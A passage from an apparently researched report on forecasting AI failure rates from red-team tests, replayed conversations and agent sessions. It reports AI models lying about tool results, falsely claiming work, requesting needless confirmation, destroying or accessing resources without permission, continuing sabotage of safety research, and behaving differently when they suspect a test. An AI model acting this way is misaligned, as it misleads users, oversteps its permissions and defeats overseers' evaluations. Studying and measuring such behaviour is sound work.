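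The 12 pressure levels have an order but no unit, so we can't say that level 8 is twice as much pressure as level 4. An agent at a higher level has also seen the safe tool fail more often, so the effect of pressure can't be separated from the effect of repeated failure. It's also unclear where normal use would fall on the scale, since real tools mostly work. Factors outside the scale can matter just as much. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's score for choosing them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tools did the same things and the agent received the same warnings about them.

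Session length is at least measurable, and developers know its normal range. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), trip-planning agents met fewer of their constraints as sessions grew longer and as tools became less stable. But *AgentDecept* (2026), which tested nine models for deception, found no consistent increase in deception in longer sessions. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the kind of failure. *AgentDecept* pairs each of its 477 pressured tasks with a matched task without pressure, so it can measure how much a given pressure multiplies failures. However, the unpressured tasks are still test tasks, so their failure rate isn't a deployment failure rate.

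The closest thing to an Arrhenius curve comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They set language models to attack chat models, in more than 600 pairings, and measured the gap in general ability between attacker and target. For each target, success followed an S-shaped curve as the attacker's advantage grew:

log(success rate / (1 − success rate)) = a · gap + b

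The researchers had to fit a and b separately for each target, because developers train their models for safety to different degrees. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their general ability suggested. The curve can forecast what a stronger attacker would achieve, but no point on it represents an ordinary user, such as someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, because that person isn't attacking the model at all.

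*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Each model ran only once per benchmark, so some of the disagreement may be noise, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found contradictory rankings. The tests seem to measure different behaviors, since models would keep roughly the same order if the tests differed only in difficulty.

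### Test and production rates for four chat models

Even without a scale of difficulty, a developer could still hope to find a stable ratio empirically, and OpenAI's data allow a check. The company reports how its models perform on Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that it chose because they had made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares these results with failure rates in production traffic (real conversations with the deployed models) for nine categories of disallowed content and four releases of the GPT-5 series.

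GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the harassment prompts. In production, it produced disallowed harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 turns. The test failure rate was about 330 times the production rate (0.21 / 0.000634). Before the release, OpenAI had estimated from more typical conversations that 46.6 of every 100,000 outputs would violate the harassment policy (99.9534% would not).

The table gives this ratio for every category and model, rounded to the nearest ten above 100.

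| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1,180 | 1,280 | 800 | 1,230 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 750 | 420 | 340 | 330 | 2.3 |
| Sexual content | 78 | 120 | 44 | 61 | 2.8 |
| Self-harm | 910 | 1,310 | 940 | 350 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 51 | 210 | 84 | 180 | 4.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 380 | 930 | 130 | 280 | 7.4 |
| Hate | 1,030 | 420 | 120 | 150 | 8.7 |
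| Non-violent wrongdoing | 370 | 690 | 580 | 0 | |
| Extremism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

No single ratio works across categories. In adversarial testing, GPT-5.4 failed about 2.5 times as often on violence prompts as on sexual-content prompts, but in production it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence. Ranking the two problems by their test failure rates would therefore have put them in the wrong order for production.

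A separate ratio for each category is more accurate, at least for violence. A developer who applied one model's violence ratio to another model would have been off by a factor of 1.6 at most. For hate, the ratio from GPT-5 would have predicted 5.6 failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 39.0. The developer could not have known in advance which categories' ratios would carry over between models.

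Models with the same test score can also fail at different rates in production. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both failed on 0.9% of the test prompts about sexual content involving minors, but in production GPT-5.2 failed three times as often as GPT-5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes error-prone models that had benchmark scores like those of more reliable ones.

None of the four models failed on the extremism prompts, yet all four produced some extremist content in production, at rates of up to 4.6 per 100,000 turns. Kaur shows that the evidence a test provides depends on how differently safe and unsafe models would score on it, and here all four models had no failures despite quite different production rates. But OpenAI reported that the next model, GPT-5.5, failed on 7.5% of the extremism prompts.

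### Why the ratio moves

Suppose that prompts like those in the test make up a share h of production traffic, and that the model fails on a share p of them. Let r be the rate of failures from all other prompts, per turn of total traffic. Then

production failure rate = h · p + r

ratio = p / (h · p + r)

If r were zero, the ratio would be 1/h. GPT-5.4's ratio of 61 for sexual content would then mean that prompts as hard as those in the test make up about 1.6% of traffic, and its ratio of 1,230 for violence would mean about 0.08%. The differences between categories reflect what users ask for, how OpenAI chose the prompts, and how safe the model is.

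The ratio stays the same across models only if h stays constant and r changes in proportion to p. The second condition is doubtful for Challenging Prompts, because OpenAI chose them from the failures of earlier models. Developers work on known failures, so a new model may improve more on those prompts than on others.

For example, a model might fail on 10% of the test prompts. If those prompts make up 1 in 10,000 production turns, they cause 10 failures per million turns. If all other prompts cause another 10, the ratio of the test failure rate to the production failure rate is 5,000. The developer then cuts the test failure rate to 1%, but the new training also raises the other failures to 20 per million. The production rate rises from 20 to 21 per million, and the ratio falls to about 480. Something like this may have happened with hate between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The test failure rate fell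 from 11.7% to 2.1%, while the production rate rose from 11.4 to 17.8 per 100,000.

The production rate can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within a deployment than it changed between one model and the next. Changes in usage may not explain all of this variation, because OpenAI also updated its system prompts and other settings during this time. Whatever the cause, the ratio between a fixed test score and the production rate would have changed too.

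### Forecasting GPT-5.4 from its test scores

Williams and colleagues allowed for a more flexible relationship than a constant ratio. For each category, they took the test failure rate x and the production rate q of the three earlier models and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log q = α · log x + β

This is the same as q = e^β · x^α. If α is 1, the ratio q/x is constant. If α is 0.5, a test score four times as high goes with a production rate twice as high. If α is 0, the test score does not help predict the production rate.

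Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the researchers added half a failure to each count before fitting. They then put GPT-5.4's test score into each line to forecast its production rate. After seeing the actual rates, they found and corrected an error in this calculation, which improved the forecasts overall. The table shows the corrected forecasts and the values of α calculated from the published rates. Production rates are per 100,000 turns.

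| Category | α | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's production rate | GPT-5.4's production rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.4 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 0.4 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.6 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Sexual content | −1.0 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 0.2 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
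| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The test scores added very little to what OpenAI already knew from production. Five of the nine forecasts were within a factor of two, and two more only just missed it. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gave a closer forecast in five of the nine categories, and in the other four, the two forecasts differed by about 12% at most.

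The values of α help explain why. Most are far below 1, so the lines mostly predict little change. The violence forecast was good partly because the violence rate changed little. For sexual content and violent wrongdoing, α is negative, meaning that the earlier models that did worse in the test tended to do better in production. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the sexual-content prompts, so the line predicted a lower production rate, but the actual rate rose. With only three points per line, chance can easily produce a negative slope, and there's no good reason to think that failing a safety test makes a model safer.

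Non-violent wrongdoing has the α closest to 1, and its forecast was too low by a factor of 16. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts in this category, while the earlier models failed on 7.7% to 16.3%. The researchers added half a failure to GPT-5.4's count, which, judging by the forecast, gave it a score of about 0.15%, about a fiftieth of the lowest score used to fit the line. A score that low implies a test of around 300 prompts, so by the 3/n bound the true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 1%. Even at 1%, the line would forecast only about 3 failures per 100,000 turns, compared with the 11.4 observed.

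The forecast for extremism was even worse, at 0.1 against an actual 4.6. The earlier models had all scored zero, so the data could hardly determine a slope. Both of the very bad forecasts were too low and came from a perfect test score.

### Predicting only the direction

A developer might accept a test that predicts only whether a failure will become more or less common. Across the three model changes, production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the test score moved in the same direction in seven of those cases.

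Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the score stayed at zero and so predicted nothing. In the other three, the test predicted the wrong direction, twice for violent wrongdoing and once for sexual content. Without the three extremism cases, the test was right in seven of ten cases. Coin flips would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Including small changes, the test was right in 16 of 27 cases.

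Deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues' term for replaying real conversations with the new model, correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the same 13 changes. The changes were therefore predictable, but the Challenging Prompts missed many of them.

### How much the chat data can show

Some of the change in the ratios is noise. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 200,000 conversations for each of the three earlier models. If they graded one turn per conversation, GPT-5.1's self-harm rate of 5.5 per 100,000 is based on about 11 failures. The true rate could then plausibly be from 2.7 to 9.8 per 100,000, and the ratio from about 730 to 2,600. Noise of this size could explain the changes in the violence ratios, but not the fall in the hate ratio from 1,030 to 120, unless the test scores were also very noisy.

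False alarms by the language models that graded the turns distort the production failure rate far more than the test failure rate. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless production turn in 50,000, that would add 2 failures per 100,000 turns, more than half of GPT-5.4's measured self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000. The true ratio of test to production failure rates would then be about 760 instead of 350.

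Grading errors can also distort test results. GPT-5.5 appeared to fail on 13.2% of the hate prompts, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced this to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, but its policies permit such translations. A developer who trusted a conversion ratio would have forecast more than twice as much hateful output in production because of these permitted translations.

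The data also come from a single developer and cover only a filtered part of its traffic, which excludes business customers, file attachments and coding agents. The Challenging Prompts are a fixed set of old failures. A live red team, which searches for whatever breaks the current model, would probably find a higher failure rate, with the difference depending on its skill and the time it had.

For that reason, a ratio for live red-teaming would probably be even less stable. The Challenging Prompts came from real users, and Williams and colleagues treat them as a strong example of traditional testing, but a scenario that a red team writes from scratch may have no counterpart in production.

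### The missing data for agents

No comparable set of paired rates seems to exist for language-model agents. Many studies have measured one of the two rates.

*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports average covert action rates of 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5 across 24 test environments. To get a comparable production rate, someone would have to search real agent sessions for covert actions using the same definition. The definitions need to match because Apollo Research's figures fell slightly when it adopted a stricter one in a single environment.

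Williams and colleagues measured how often several kinds of misaligned behavior occurred in about 120,000 production sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent, but they report no adversarial test of the same behaviors. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI evaluated coding agents on internal traffic and also tested whether the model avoids destroying data by accident. To get comparable test and production failure rates, OpenAI would have to apply the same definition of accidental destruction to both the test and the internal traffic.

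Self-driving cars offer a partial comparison. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Fremont and colleagues that ran scenarios in a simulator and then with a real car on a test track. The study found that 62.5% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. This is good evidence that the car behaves similarly in both settings. Estimating a failure rate per mile on public roads would also require knowing how often the car encounters each scenario.

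Pan and colleagues conclude that tests of agents on simulated tasks need to be checked against field observations before they can support estimates of failure rates. They also warn against estimating these rates from public registries of agent incidents, since the registries don't record how much the agents were used.

A developer would need many sessions to compile such pairs. If agents failed in a particular way 5 times per 100,000 sessions, the 120,000 coding sessions would contain about six such failures. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from less than half to more than twice the measured rate. The developer would also have to repeat the measurement for several models to learn whether the ratio was stable.

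## How well does replaying real conversations predict failure rates?

A developer does not need to convert a red-team failure rate if it can test a new model on real user requests. Deployment simulation does this by having the new model write new replies in past conversations. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast failure rates for OpenAI's chat models and also tried it on coding agents. Most of their forecasts for GPT-5.4, a chat model, were within a factor of two of the rates they later measured. But on their main test, the forecasts did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

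### Replaying a conversation with a new model

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a dispute with a landlord. To see how GPT-5.4 would behave, researchers keep everything up to the third question, throw away GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user turns at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible turn the same chance. Keep the conversation up to and including that turn (the prefix) and delete the rest.
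2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each known kind of failure, and count how many replies contain it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

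A random sample of real conversations contains each kind of situation about as often as it occurs in real use, so nobody has to estimate those frequencies separately. Only the developer has recent logs to sample from, but outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public chat data.

The result is still an approximation, because the prefixes come from people using the old model and contain that model's earlier replies. The method also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve their estimates.

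The forecast and the later measurement both rely on the same grader, so a match between them doesn't prove that the grader is right. If the grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, both rates will be half of what they should be, and the forecast can still look accurate.

### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

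Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcomes, although they were not made entirely before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

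In 11 of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4's real failure rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of about 1.5 or more. The table lists these categories from largest to smallest change, with rates per 100,000 turns.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
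| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

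The forecast for violent wrongdoing matched the real rate to the last published digit. The rate of lying about tools (misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result) more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

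The forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate in 15 of the 20 categories, compared with 13 when GPT-5.2's old rates were used as forecasts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5-series releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

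Simulation was good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. It correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in the nine categories that the Challenging Prompts cover. Nine of the 13 come from the retrospective studies, but the predictions for all four from GPT-5.4 were also correct. The one miss was sexual content for GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 turns while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Small changes were harder to predict, and with those included the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases.

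Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, measured on a log scale across 60 pairs of category and release. This is less impressive than it sounds because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 when the simulation is the forecast and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are.

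The main registered hypothesis was that simulation would beat the old rates. To compare them, the researchers used the binomial negative log-likelihood, where a lower score is better:

score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of failures found in N graded turns. This score gives much more weight to common failures. For example, the simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was 127.2 per 100,000 turns, which was too low by a factor of 2.5 compared with the real rate of 322.3. The extremism forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5, but the penalty for the error on fabricated facts was about 40 times as large.

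Simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers calculated that if each category were equally likely to favor either method, simulation would do at least this well 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the data don't support the hypothesis.

They don't refute it either, because the result depends largely on a few categories. Simulation would have had the better average score if the fabricated facts category were excluded, and would have been much further behind if lying about tools were excluded.

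The researchers also hypothesized that simulation would give more accurate forecasts than the Challenging Prompts. The evidence for this changed as they revised their forecasts and corrected errors.

| Stage | p-value against old rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
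| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One error was in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and fixing it made them stronger. The other was in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which someone had copied as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000 turns. This made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were.

The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Nine categories allow 512 possible patterns of wins and losses, and 24 of them favor simulation at least as much as the observed pattern does. Two more such patterns would have put the p-value above 0.05. Williams and colleagues say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Simulation probably beats the Challenging Prompts, which were a poor guide in the previous section, but this test is weak evidence for that.

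Williams and colleagues argue that large changes matter most to a developer, and in eight of the 11 categories in the table above, the simulation's forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than GPT-5.2's real rate was. In the other nine categories, where rates barely moved, the forecast was closer in only three. However, a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, only which changes the simulation forecasts. In eight categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and it was closer than that rate to GPT-5.4's real rate in only four of them.

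Comparing two simulated rates helps with this. For harassment, the forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 turns and GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6, which implies almost no change. Comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would instead suggest a large improvement. Scaling that real rate by 36.5/37.6 gives 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. OpenAI now compares simulated rates with each other in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

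### Unrealistic environments and changing inputs

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different things than they sent the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment. The model and inputs then matched real use, so any gap between the simulated and real failure rates came from the environment, apart from chance. They also compared this run with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's prefixes in the same simulated environment, so the gap between those two came from the change in prefixes.

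The two errors multiply to give the total:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes / real rate)

If the environment halves the measured failure rate and the old conversation prefixes double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right only by coincidence.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating replies through different software than the product uses, and they say they have since fixed this.

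This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the GPT-5.2 conversations ended in January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 ones took place in March, so users had little time to change their habits. A bigger change in the product could make the inputs matter much more.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a more accurate replay environment. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own past conversations, the resulting failure rates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior such as deception.

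These improvements changed OpenAI's methods so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast about 56 harassing outputs per 100,000 turns. The GPT-5.6 card forecasts 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new methods, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the more than sixfold drop probably comes from the change in methods. A developer has to keep using its old method long enough to check the forecasts made with it.

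### Why agents are harder to replay

A chat model's reply often depends only on the text of the conversation, which the developer has. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original session. The developer often can't rebuild all of these as they were, and running an unreleased agent on the live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to forecast.

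Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 took over each session at the final turn, and GPT-5.4 supplied the response to each of its tool calls.

The simulator could read the original session, so it could return the same result if the new agent made the same call. Reading the session also helped it reproduce events such as service outages, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands there that needed no outside access. It could also look up past tool calls and their results, and had read-only access to some network services.

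To check the realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. The second figure is about what guessing would produce.

That is a large improvement, but it does not show that the simulated failure rates are accurate. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and a different judge might detect other flaws. Serious failures are also so rare that they hardly affect the judge's score. If the simulator left out the one situation in a thousand that leads an agent to delete someone's data, nearly every pair of endings would still look equally real.

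A more direct check is to replay an agent on its own past sessions and compare failure rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 and found that the simulated and real rates of misaligned behavior agreed "just about, within error bars".

The simulated tools may also be wrong about the physical world, even if they match what the software reports. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a smart-home simulator with real lights. The simulator passed all 240 trials, but a camera recorded 42 failures lasting less than a second. In some, a lamp was still lit just after the agent had switched it off. This matters less for a coding agent, which works mostly with files, than for one that controls machines.

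### Agent forecasts in later releases

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in internal coding work. An action counts as serious if it rates at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means that a reasonable user would not expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one real case, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three specific virtual machines. It could not find them, so it chose three others, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

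When OpenAI monitored real internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw an increase about as large as the forecast. This is evidence that replay can predict changes in agents' behavior, but some of the prefixes came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the previous model's sessions.

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. That is 63 per 100,000 tasks for Astra (Wilson interval about 45 to 88) and 135 for Sol (about 107 to 169), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted an access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking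 for permission.

The comparison between the two agents is more reliable than either agent's rate. Both faced the same tasks, simulated tools and monitor, so many errors affect both equally. But the judge mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones only 42.6% of the time, so the two were still distinguishable. Astra was also more likely than Sol to mention in its reasoning that it was being tested. When OpenAI left out tasks where either agent mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

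The rates also cover only OpenAI employees' tasks, and only those whose files and history the company could recover. OpenAI warns against treating the rates as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. A customer's agent may have different tools and permissions, and fewer people who know what it might do may be watching it.

### Restarting Claude Code just before the damage

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a different kind of replay. Researchers searched internal sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for cases where a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. They cut each session just before the destructive action and had Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each generate the next action. A grader model then classified that action as destructive or not.

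Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each chose a destructive action less than half the time, even though a model had already chosen one at the same point. Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often.

These rates are closer to red-team failure rates than to deployment failure rates, because Anthropic chose the sessions because they contained failures. To estimate the deployment failure rate, Anthropic would also need to sample sessions without failures.

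Selecting failures can also bias a comparison between models. If two agents fail equally often but in different situations, replaying only sessions where the first agent failed will make that agent look worse. Anthropic therefore used sessions from both models. Mythos Preview did better on both sets, but the size of its lead depended heavily on which model had produced the sessions.

The same system card reports that outside testers had models continue sessions in which an agent had already taken small steps to undermine safety research. A late pre-release version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. But the testers saw no case where Mythos Preview started such sabotage unprompted. The 7% rate would apply in deployment only if something else had started the sabotage, and the testers could not say how often that would happen.

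### Failures that replay misses

Auditing simulated replies for new kinds of failure has succeeded once so far, and only in hindsight. Williams and colleagues found that such an audit would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. Calculator hacking was also easy to catch, because it was more common than any other misaligned behavior they tracked in that model.

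For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurs in no more than about 3 in 100,000 turns. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average and almost certainly at least ten. But their conclusion assumes that the audit notices every new behavior that appears ten times, and one success at finding a common failure is weak evidence for that assumption.

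Graders identify most of the misaligned behaviors by reading the model's reasoning. If a future model's reasoning is less clear, or if the model hides its intentions, the graders could miss the same failures before and after release.

A replay can miss very rare failures because its sample is too small. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but it would happen about 100 times a month in a service with a billion monthly conversations.

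Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for this afterwards. This technique, called importance sampling, is much easier here than with hand-written red-team scenarios because the developer sets the sampling probabilities and can calculate every importance weight. For example, a developer could have an inexpensive model score ten million real prefixes for risk, then replay the high-scoring ones more often. The replay would still tend to miss failures on prefixes that the model rates as safe.

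Oversampling doesn't help with uses that never appear in the logs. If a new agent can make payments and its predecessor could not, no past session shows what users will ask it to buy or how a fraudulent seller might respond. Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about such jumps in what a model can do. Old sessions also lack the attacks that people will adapt to the new model. Developers still have to invent these new uses and attacks to test them, as red teams do.

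## Do AI agents behave in tests as they do in use?

An invented test can change the behavior it is supposed to measure, so that an agent fails at a different rate in the test than in the same situation in real use.

Suppose an agent would fail in 10% of real cases of some kind, and such cases arise once in 1,000 sessions, so it would fail 100 times per million sessions. If the agent recognizes half of the test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured failure rate is 5% and the developer forecasts 50 failures. If it instead concludes in half of the runs that nothing around it is real, and fails in 40% of those, the measured rate is 25% and the forecast is 250. Both forecasts use the correct frequency for these cases, so better usage data would not reveal either error. Importance weights don't help either, because they correct for how often testers pick a situation, and the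 error here comes from the agent behaving differently in that situation when it is tested.

### How easily a model can spot a test

Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model, the detector, and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. Second, they searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves well). Third, they searched it for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will check or score the work.

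| Source of the transcripts | Detector calls it a test | Model states it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (math) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
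| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

In every group of traditional tests, the detector recognized 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The false alarms in production came largely from users trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments. The production data are all chats, while several of the tests had the model work as an agent, so part of the gap between tests and production may come from the kind of work.

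Nearly all of the 26.8% comes from one of the 15 sets of scheming tests, in which GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.7% of samples. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the other sets, although the detector identified almost all of those transcripts as tests too.

### Recognizing, stating and acting

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one while it works, and if it does notice, it may not say so or act on it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) treats how often a model says unprompted that it is being tested as a lower bound on awareness, and how often it recognizes a test when asked as closer to an upper bound. For GPT-5.2 on the scheming tests, these rates are 27% and 100%.

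A model's internal activations don't yet reliably predict whether its answers will show awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) searched the activations of six open-weight models for a direction that separates test prompts from real chats. Given one prompt of each kind, the test prompt could be identified from each model's best layer more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and such signs was below 0.19 for every model. For four of the six, it was no better than with a random direction. The study used single prompts, and none of the models was working as an agent.

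A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning testing in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when the context looked like a test. They then resampled the main model's reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like contexts, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65 points. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, the result doesn't show how often such behavior arises without deliberate training.

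There is less evidence that awareness of being tested changes what models do. A monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rated how much stated awareness influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The ratings averaged 1.14 out of 4 in the scheming tests and 0.0006 in real conversations. But they are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, not a comparison of outcomes with and without that awareness.

*SayDo* (2026) compares how models that control simulated robots act when they suspect a test and when they don't. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Even if it had suspected a test in a fifth of its episodes, this difference would have lowered its overall rate only from 39% to 36%. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since a model may suspect a test mainly when the danger is obvious.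 The researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, but then concluded that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

### Tests that make an agent look too safe

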